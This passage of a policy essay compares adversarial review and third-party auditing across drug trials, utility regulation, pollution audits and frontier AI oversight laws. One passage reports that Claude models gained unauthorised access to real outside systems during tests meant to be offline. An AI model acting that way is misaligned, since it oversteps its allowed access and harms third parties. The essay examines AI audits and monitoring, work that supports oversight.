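*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used 107 such reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Its Tamiflu analysis covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and people who took it as a precaution were less likely to get flu symptoms, but it had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It seemed to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 adults treated, but no trial had defined pneumonia, and the effect was not significant in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form. Tamiflu also caused one extra person to vomit for every 22 adults treated.

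The review did not rule out that Tamiflu prevents some hospital admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from about eight more admissions per 1,000 adults treated to nine fewer. In Kaiser's article, about 17 per 1,000 infected patients on the placebo went to hospital, so the drug might still have halved that number.

Roche rejected the review's conclusions. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, whose work a Roche grant supported, reported in *The Lancet* that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza, while the Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms. Counting only confirmed cases seems sensible, since an antiviral can't cure a flu that the patient doesn't have, but it could bias the comparison. The trials confirmed some infections by a rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found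 that such rises were 8% less common with Tamiflu. If the drug itself suppresses antibodies, some treated patients who had flu were left out of the infected group.

The dispute has narrowed since then. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points to observational studies in which severely ill patients were less likely to die if they took the drug, though no randomised trials could confirm this. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled trials of infected outpatients and again found no significant reduction in hospital admissions.

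The FDA had seen Roche's data years before Cochrane did, and Tamiflu's American label said the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Officials and doctors who relied on journal articles were most at risk of being misled.

### What patients' records changed in Study 329

In a trial called Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, compared the antidepressant paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 adolescents. In 2001 Keller and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a medical communications company had drafted their article. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

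*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan. Average depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 2001 article had based its favourable conclusion on other outcomes. Le Noury and colleagues also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, whereas the article had reported five.

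Some of the change came from reading the forms where doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers had these forms for 34% of participants, and reclassified some events from "mood lability" to the more serious "suicidality". They had mostly chosen patients who left the trial early. Choosing those patients was a good way to find missed harms, but it does not show how often the company misclassified events across the whole trial.

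Keller and several co-authors replied that they had chosen the additional outcomes before they knew who was taking which drug, and denied misleading anyone. GSK, which had supplied the records, said the findings on suicidal behaviour were consistent with warnings already on the label. Two of the reanalysts declared that they had worked as paid experts for people suing GSK. Other researchers can check the reanalysis against the published data, which is more useful than trying to decide which side had the worse conflict of interest.

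The FDA had already judged Study 329 a failed trial in 2002. Its staff also asked GSK about events filed under "emotional lability", and GSK's 2003 answer pointed to more suicidal behaviour on paroxetine. As with Tamiflu, a regulator with the data had noticed important problems more than a decade before the public reanalysis. These cases therefore support giving reviewers the underlying records more than they support making reviewers hostile. Researchers who combine trials have also become more careful. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, used only figures they could verify against a source.

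### When the agency overrules its critics

An agency may not act on a weakness even after reviewers find it. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers about the conflicting trials of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Dunn (2021) reports in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* that ten advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

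FDA staff disagreed about Biogen's drug aducanumab. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the statistical review as critical and the neurological review as glowing. The statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. But the agency had combined its views with Biogen's in one briefing document, and some advisers found it hard to tell the two apart (Oakes, 2020, *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*).

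In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different legal route, accelerated approval, which requires an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA used the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain as that measure. Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed this route. The closest it came was a vote on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, in which five members said yes and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

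Three advisers resigned (Buntz, 2021, *Three members of FDA advisory committee resign after aducanumab approval*). Biogen withdrew the drug in 2024, citing financial concerns. A later trial found that lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline, so the FDA's theory had some basis. But the committee never had a chance to question that theory as grounds for approval. If an agency changes the basis for a decision after a public review, it should ask the reviewers about the new basis before it decides.

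### A fight over data-centre demand

In July 2025 Georgia Power asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve 9,885 megawatts (MW) of new capacity, equal to about 70% of its existing capacity. This was a need claim, because by law the commission could approve the request only if it found that customers would need the power. The company forecast that peak summer demand would grow by 56%, from 17,288 MW in 2025 to 26,979 MW in 2031, mainly because of data centres.

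The forecast allowed for the chance that a developer would choose Georgia, choose Georgia Power and finish the project, and for the share of its announced power the project would use. For example, if those chances were 50%, 80% and 90%, and the project was likely to use 70% of its announced power, a 1,000 MW data centre would add about 252 MW to the forecast on average. The forecast therefore depended on these percentages. Capitol Beat reported that the company and the commission's advocacy staff, who argue for the public interest, had agreed in July that there was too little history to support many of the assumptions.

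#### What the staff found

Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) presented the staff's case in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, comparing the company's forecasts for large customers in 2025 with the demand those customers had reached by 31 July.

| Forecast | How far it exceeded actual demand |
|---|---|
| 2023 update | 454% |
| Original forecast for the 2025 plan | 126% |
| February 2025 revision | 84% |
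| August 2025, used in the application | 16% |

This is good evidence that the earlier forecasts were too high, but the percentages probably exaggerate the errors. They compare a full-year forecast with demand in July, and some of the missing demand could have arrived by December. They also cover only 11 projects.

The staff found that 33 of 135 data-centre projects had left Georgia Power's list since 2023. But three of them had become too small to count as large customers, and the company had never made an offer to another nine. The model already accounted for some projects failing, so the departures would show a bias only if there were more than it predicted. The staff said it was unclear whether the model allowed for so many.

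Other faults were easier to establish. The model assigned a developer with an option to buy land the same 100% chance of choosing Georgia as one that owned the site. The staff proposed 50% for an option, though that was a judgement too. They also requested documents and found seven data centres whose planned growth in demand did not match their contracts, and two more with other input errors. Correcting these mistakes would lower the forecast by at most about 220 MW, less than 1% of peak demand.

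The lack of contracts mattered much more. Nearly 70% of the requested capacity was for growth that no contract covered. Limiting the forecast to signed contracts would lower it by 4,506 MW in 2031 and save about $17.5 billion in capacity costs. The staff's main recommendation was to approve just 3,125 MW, according to The Augusta Press' *Tentative agreement with Georgia Power could mean new capacity for data centers*.

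The threat of a challenge had already improved the forecast. While defending its plan in an earlier case that year, Georgia Power began scoring how likely each project was to sign a contract. Before that, according to Trokey and colleagues, it had no clear method. The scoring helped lower the forecast for the next few years.

#### What the commission decided

On 10 December, the day the final hearing opened, the staff and Georgia Power settled. Nine days later, the commissioners unanimously approved all 9,885 MW. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* requires the company to guarantee its forecast revenue from large customers for 2029 to 2031, and to use that revenue to keep a typical household's bill at least $8.50 a month lower than it would otherwise be. That saves the household at least $306 over three years, but the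 bill can still rise for other reasons.

Trokey testified that the settlement met the staff's main concern, which was to protect customers from a speculative forecast. The settlement protects them for three years, but a gas plant may operate for several decades. The staff had also warned that once the commission approved a plant, it would have little power to keep the costs off customers' bills. In its order, the commission relied on the new protections and did not say whose forecast was more accurate.

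The settlement left the dispute to opponents who had less information. GPB News (2025) reports that Georgia Power treated its modelling as a trade secret. Two non-profits, Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface, asked to see confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement. The chairman granted them a hearing on the request, but the commission approved the plants the same day, so any access would come too late to affect the decision.

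Later evidence has been better for the company. By August 2026 its parent, Southern Company, had contracts with large customers for 17,000 MW (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). In November, Southern's chief executive said data-centre growth was up 52% on a year earlier (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*). Demand that was speculative in 2025 may therefore be turning into contracts. But Southern also operates in other states, and a customer with a contract may use less power than it reserved. Only the demand Georgia Power records from 2029 onwards can show whether it needed all the plants.

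Similar disputes have spread to other grids. In November 2026 state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor for PJM, a large regional grid operator, urged the operator to delay an auction for generating capacity until it had removed data centres from its forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs meant to weed out speculative projects. If a tariff makes developers commit money before anyone builds a plant for them, a regulator learns more than it would from their announcements.

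### What adversarial review costs

Georgia charged the company $475,131 to consider its application, less than 0.003% of the $17.5 billion at stake between the two forecasts. That figure excludes what the parties spent on lawyers and experts. Utilities can usually recover such costs through their rates, so customers may end up paying for both sides of the case.

The Georgia case took less than five months. The Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked for about another month, and the chairman refused, although the legal deadline was not until March. Two newly elected commissioners were due to take office in January, so both sides may have cared about the date for reasons other than the evidence. Delay does harm when a product works or customers need the power, and an opponent who cannot win on the evidence may seek delay instead. An agency can limit delay by setting the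 timetable in advance and making the applicant hand over its records at the start.

Funding outside groups can reduce the gap in resources. California makes utilities pay the reasonable costs of eligible groups that contribute substantially to a commission's decision, and the utilities pass the cost on to customers. A group can qualify without winning outright, so it has a reason to bring useful evidence even when it expects the commission to approve most of the utility's plan.

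Few AI products would justify a hearing on the scale of Georgia's. An agency with hundreds of applications could require every company to keep its raw data available, but reanalyse only a sample itself and hold contested hearings only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### Testing the opponents' evidence

Opponents in a hearing have interests too. The Southern Renewable Energy Association, which represents renewable energy developers, asked the Georgia commission for more competitive procurement, from which its members could profit. The association may still be right that competition would lower bills, but the commission should ask it for the same proof it would ask of Georgia Power.

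After the vote, Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame-duck Commission Sides with Georgia Power and Data Centers* (2025) put the plan's initial cost at about $20 billion and said customers could "easily" pay $50 billion to $60 billion once financing, profit and other costs were included. Before using the higher estimate, an official should ask how many years it covers, whether it allows for inflation, and how much of the bill data centres would pay. For Georgia Power's promise of $8.50 a month, the official should similarly first check what bills would have been without the new plants.

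Unions, competitors and advocacy groups should have to disclose who paid for their evidence and hand over the data and calculations behind it. They should also list the analyses they ran, including any that favored the applicant, and provide a witness who can answer questions. Regulators should check these groups' past forecasts the same way they would check an applicant's.

These tests are compatible with placing the burden of proof on the applicant. If a company has to show that its truck is safe, a union can object that nobody tested the truck in fog, without having to prove that it would crash. But if the union says the trucks will cause 50 extra deaths a year, it is making its own factual claim and needs evidence. The agency should not hold a lack of data against the union, however, if the company has the data and refuses to share them.

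## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Few agencies can reanalyse the data behind every application, let alone hold a hearing on each one. Many rely on a third-party auditor, a body outside both the company and the agency that checks the company's claims. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

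### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants in its more polluting industries to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor whom the state pollution board had approved, and the auditor measured its smoke and waste water. The board could shut down plants with very bad readings.

In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers also later repeated a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

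Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where genuine readings would rarely cluster.

These audits were almost useless to the board. Even if every reported violation was real, 56% of the plants with a clean report (52 of every 93) were over the limit. An official who ignored the audits and assumed that each plant had a 59% chance of breaking the limit would have done nearly as well.

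Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board, made most of the reduction.

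The experiment cannot show which change helped most, because the 233 plants got random assignment, the common pool and the repeat checks all at once. Perhaps the repeat checks would have been enough to keep auditors honest even if plants had still hired them. Reports became more accurate after the accuracy bonus began a year later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that someone was checking their work. An agency that copies only one part of the system should therefore not expect the full 80%.

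A Gujarat auditor compared a physical measurement of smoke with a legal limit, and another engineer could soon repeat the measurement. For many AI risks, however, nobody has agreed what to measure. Independence removes one reason for an auditor to hide problems, but even a completely honest auditor could fail to find them and reach the wrong conclusion.

### When the seller pays for the rating

Credit ratings provide some evidence on the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's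 started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since the lower ones might have been too harsh. The failures before the 2008 financial crisis are clearer, because Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, listed among the causes "the pressure from financial firms that paid for the ratings". It also blamed poor computer models, the pursuit of market share, a lack of staff and weak public oversight, so a different payment system might not have prevented the failures.

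In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system much like Gujarat's, in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each complex security. Congress ultimately required only a study of the idea. The Securities and Exchange Commission completed the study in 2012 but did not adopt the system.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports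 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which gives each company until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

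The dates leave most of the important terms open:

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Each company will hire one | Whether anyone else must approve the choice |
| What may the auditor see? | The auditor will assess the company's controls | Which models, logs and staff the auditor can demand |
| When will it report? | No date | When the work must finish, and how often it must be repeated |
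| Who gets the report? | The board committee | Whether the government or the public will see it |
| What follows a bad report? | The committee should make sure problems are fixed | Any deadline, penalty or duty to stop using a model |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Another difficulty is that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will use. If the auditor then helps to write them, it will be checking its own work. The scope of the audit is also unclear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, but the December statement refers to monitoring "model safety". That is much more demanding, because a company's controls could all work as designed and still miss a danger that nobody thought to monitor.

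An agency should give a report under the accord more weight than the company's own word, because a named outsider has risked its reputation on it. But as under the old system in Gujarat, the company being checked hires the auditor. The accord also has no equivalent of the repeat checks.

### Connecticut and California license the checkers

Two states passed laws in 2026 on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) set up a pilot. California's governor signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

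| | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Government Operations Agency, with no stated limit |
| Timing | Law takes effect in October 2027; pilot ends in March 2031 | Agency must publish its criteria by January 2028 |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| Who pays the verifier | No rule | The developer may pay market rates, but payment may not depend on the result |
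| Conflicts of interest | Verifier proposes its own policy | Agency must consider whether the verifier is free of the developer's control |
| Access to a developer's records | No power to demand them | No power to demand them |
| Use in court | Only in private suits over injury or property damage | Relevant but not conclusive in suits over harm |

California's ban on paying by result is sensible, but it doesn't remove a verifier's main incentive to go easy on a developer. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report that ends the contract would cost it $2.5 million, even though the fee for that report was fixed. With so few frontier developers, the verifier would find it hard to replace that income. To address this incentive, California would have to limit a developer's freedom to choose or dismiss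 its verifier.

Connecticut's pilot has a different weakness, which is that a developer could choose the verifier with the most lenient standard. Under the act, each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, and the department decides which applicants to approve. Five verifiers could therefore apply five different standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the pilot as using risk standards set by the state.

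Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of satisfying each of the five verifiers, independently of the others. If the state assigned one verifier at random, the model would have a 20% chance of passing. If the developer could try all five and publicise only a success, the chance would rise to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Verifiers must share data with the department, so the department could close this gap by making them report every developer that approaches them, including those that withdraw.

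The Connecticut act gives developers and verifiers some reasons to be careful. A developer cannot use its verification in court if it materially misled the verifier, ignored a required correction or acted recklessly. The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Verifiers must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change. But the department can act on a harm only after someone notices it. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after the pilot begins, which is too soon for many rare harms to show up.

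Neither state lets verification replace its own judgement. Connecticut bars it as evidence when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement case. California's agency must publish a notice that the agency's criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A verifier's annual report in California covers its methods, its funding and changes to its application, but need not include its findings about any particular developer.

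Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. According to Kalkar and colleagues, from 2028 large frontier developers there must have their catastrophic risks audited every year by outside auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. The effect of the independence requirement will depend largely on whether the state treats the audit fee itself as a financial tie. California has passed a companion law that requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and Congress is also considering compulsory audits.

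### How much assurance does an audit give?

"Audited" can mean that someone spent a week reading a company's summary or a team spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. At AAL-2, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company, including risks from theft and from models that the company uses only internally. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion. In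 January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet feasible.

The level describes how hard it would be to fool the auditor, and a high level does not mean that the model is safe. An auditor who relied on what Cruise showed them after the San Francisco crash could have missed that the car had dragged a pedestrian, as officials did. One with direct access to the car's logs would have found it. An agency should ask for an audit's level along with its conclusion, and give little weight to an AAL-1 audit on any point where the company had a reason to mislead.

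Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They recommend a body to audit the auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to check whether each requirement would improve the evidence, though the rules on disclosure and waiting periods would restrict auditors as well as create work for them.

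### What a verifier needs besides independence

An independent auditor who depends on the company for documents can still get a misleading selection. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that such an auditor would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Their example is Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The state's auditor general asked for the data but did not get credible, complete answers in time, which hampered later audits. A private verifier with no legal powers should expect similar trouble, since even a state's own auditor had it.

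Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the verifier write a plan before testing. The plan would state the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the records the verifier needs. A licensing body would check that the requests were reasonable. If the company objected, it could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The report would separate the planned tests from any the verifier added later.

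They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding. Otherwise a company could withhold the records of its worst test and still get a clean report on everything else. An agency that puts the burden of proof on the company should count such a finding against approval.

A finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined. If an employer used the same model to draft emails and screen job applicants, checking the emails would not show whether the screening was fair. Many uses would need no outside verification.

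Under their proposal, the company and the licensing body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a summary of the scope, result and limitations. That would answer most of the questions the White House accord leaves open about reporting. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. But Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

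The pool of experts is a harder problem. Many evaluators have worked with people at the frontier developers and share their ideas about which risks matter. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if they all had the same blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding people who know the setting where the system will operate, such as disability specialists for a product that disabled people will use. Several of these researchers belong to evaluation organisations, so they too may benefit if governments accept their broader view of evaluation.

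### The case for letting companies pay

Company-paid audits can start quickly. A developer can sign a contract this month, whereas a legislature might need years to create a public fund and an office to run it. California's agency has until 2028 just to publish its criteria. If models are improving fast, an imperfect audit now may prevent more harm than a better one in 2029.

Companies also know which auditors understand their systems, and can pay enough to attract them. They may share more with a firm they trust to protect their secrets. An auditor the state picked at random might need weeks to learn how the model works, or might be working for a competitor. Auditors also have reputations to protect, since a firm that approved a disastrous model would struggle to find other clients.

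These are good reasons for companies to fund audits and for audits to start before the rules are perfect, but weaker reasons for letting a company choose its own auditor. An agency could charge each developer a fee, keep a list of qualified firms without conflicts, and assign one from the list. Kalkar and colleagues favour a separate fund along these lines, with a reserve to pay for a second opinion when a company disputes a finding. The agency could vet the firms' security in advance and appoint each for a fixed term, perhaps three years, to give it time to learn the system. The company could object to a firm that worked for a rival, but could not dismiss one for being too strict.

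In Gujarat, the auditors who became more honest came from the same market as before, which suggests that assigning auditors need not reduce expertise. Access is a harder problem, because the plants were legally required to undergo audits, whereas a developer under a voluntary scheme can turn away an auditor it doesn't like. For assignment to work, a government would have to make the audit compulsory or a condition of a permit, as Illinois has done for audits in general.

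Reputation is a useful incentive for auditors when mistakes soon become public. It is less reliable for rare disasters, since an auditor could approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong. Credit rating agencies had valuable reputations too, but they still overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Repeat checks would expose careless or dishonest work much sooner. For instance, a regulator could pick one audited test in five and have a second team rerun it on the same version of the model. That would work well for a test of whether a model helps with hacking, but less well for a judgement about a company's safety culture, where two honest auditors might disagree.

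Until such a system exists, an agency will mostly receive reports from auditors the applicant hired. It should ask how much of the auditor's income comes from the applicant, whether the applicant approached or dismissed other auditors, what records the auditor asked for and did not get, and whether the applicant could change the report or block its publication. If the contract let the applicant suppress a bad report, the agency should discount a good one, much as it would discount a single passed test when it does not know how many tests the applicant ran.

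## What do frontier AI developers tell governments, and who checks it?

Most of what governments receive from frontier AI developers is documents the developers wrote about their own models. California mainly collects these documents. The European Commission can also demand the records behind them and test the models, while the US federal government runs a classified test of hacking ability for companies that volunteer. The companies in the White House accord have not agreed to show governments their auditors' reports.

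### What California receives

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A safety framework is a company's own plan for which dangers to test for and what to do if it finds them. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

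The developer writes the framework and chooses the tests, and the law requires it to follow that framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer commits a violation, such as ignoring its framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That should discourage a company from inventing a test result, but it doesn't stop a company from running a weak test and describing it accurately. The maximum fine is only 0.2% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin.

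The Office of Emergency Services can check whether a developer's documents are consistent with each other and with what whistleblowers and outside researchers say, but SB 53 does not let it run a model or demand the logs behind a risk assessment. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

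California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Most of the law's definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic published these cases, but SB 53 might not have required a report, because the definition has no category for breaking into someone else's computers. The state must start publishing annual, anonymised summaries of incidents by January 2027, and a low count in them may partly reflect this narrow definition.

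The reasoning behind SB 53 is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they do, so that later laws can be based on better evidence. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, so for now the state has limited means of checking what companies disclose. One of the 13 authors has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another author now works for the office that receives the companies' reports.

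CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Laws that require what companies already do produce less new evidence than their lists of duties suggest. Their main benefit is that a company can't quietly stop publishing its results when they become embarrassing.

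### When a company rewrites its own framework

A law that holds companies to their own promises is weaker if they can change the promises without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. Its new model scores 60, so the developer raises the limit to 70 and reports that the model complied with its framework. The report is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the change will wrongly conclude that the model met the original limit.

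OpenAI published a new version of its framework in April 2025, with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list didn't mention that OpenAI had dropped a general promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. These versions have extra training for a particular purpose and can have abilities that the original doesn't show. This case shows that a company's own list of changes can be incomplete, but one case can't show how often this happens.

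SB 53 now gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. The developer first decides what is material, so officials should keep dated copies of every framework and compare the full texts, which takes an afternoon and no technical access. They should also apply the old threshold to the new model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed updates to its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A regulator would want to know whether any model had a different status under the earlier thresholds.

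### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now require a developer to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code.

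If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer also risks a fine if it answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The penalty for incomplete answers could be very useful, but that depends on officials knowing what to ask for. If the AI Office asks for every evaluation of a model, including those the company abandoned, the company cannot report one success and omit nine failures without risking a fine. A request for only "relevant safety testing" gives the company much more room to choose which results to submit.

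The AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for the strictest duties. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to give the AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. Meta refused to sign in 2025. An evaluation may take weeks, during which millions of people could already be using the model.

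The act also mainly covers models on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. California receives more information about internal use, because SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks it poses.

### Washington's classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to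 it for up to 30 days.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it early to strengthen their defences. Public release normally comes after that. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum.

A government test has advantages over a company's. The NSA does not profit if the model does well, and a company cannot practice in private on questions it has never seen, so it has much less opportunity to pick the best of many attempts. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model could score below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon, and a high score doesn't mean the developer's safeguards are poor.

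Outsiders can't tell how good the test is. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential. Companies could train their models on the test questions, which is a good reason to keep those secret. That reason is much weaker for the procedure, such as how many times the NSA runs each test, whether the developer can contest a result, and what happens after a high score.

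In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be freer to criticise a developer than to criticise the NSA, whose test they would be checking.

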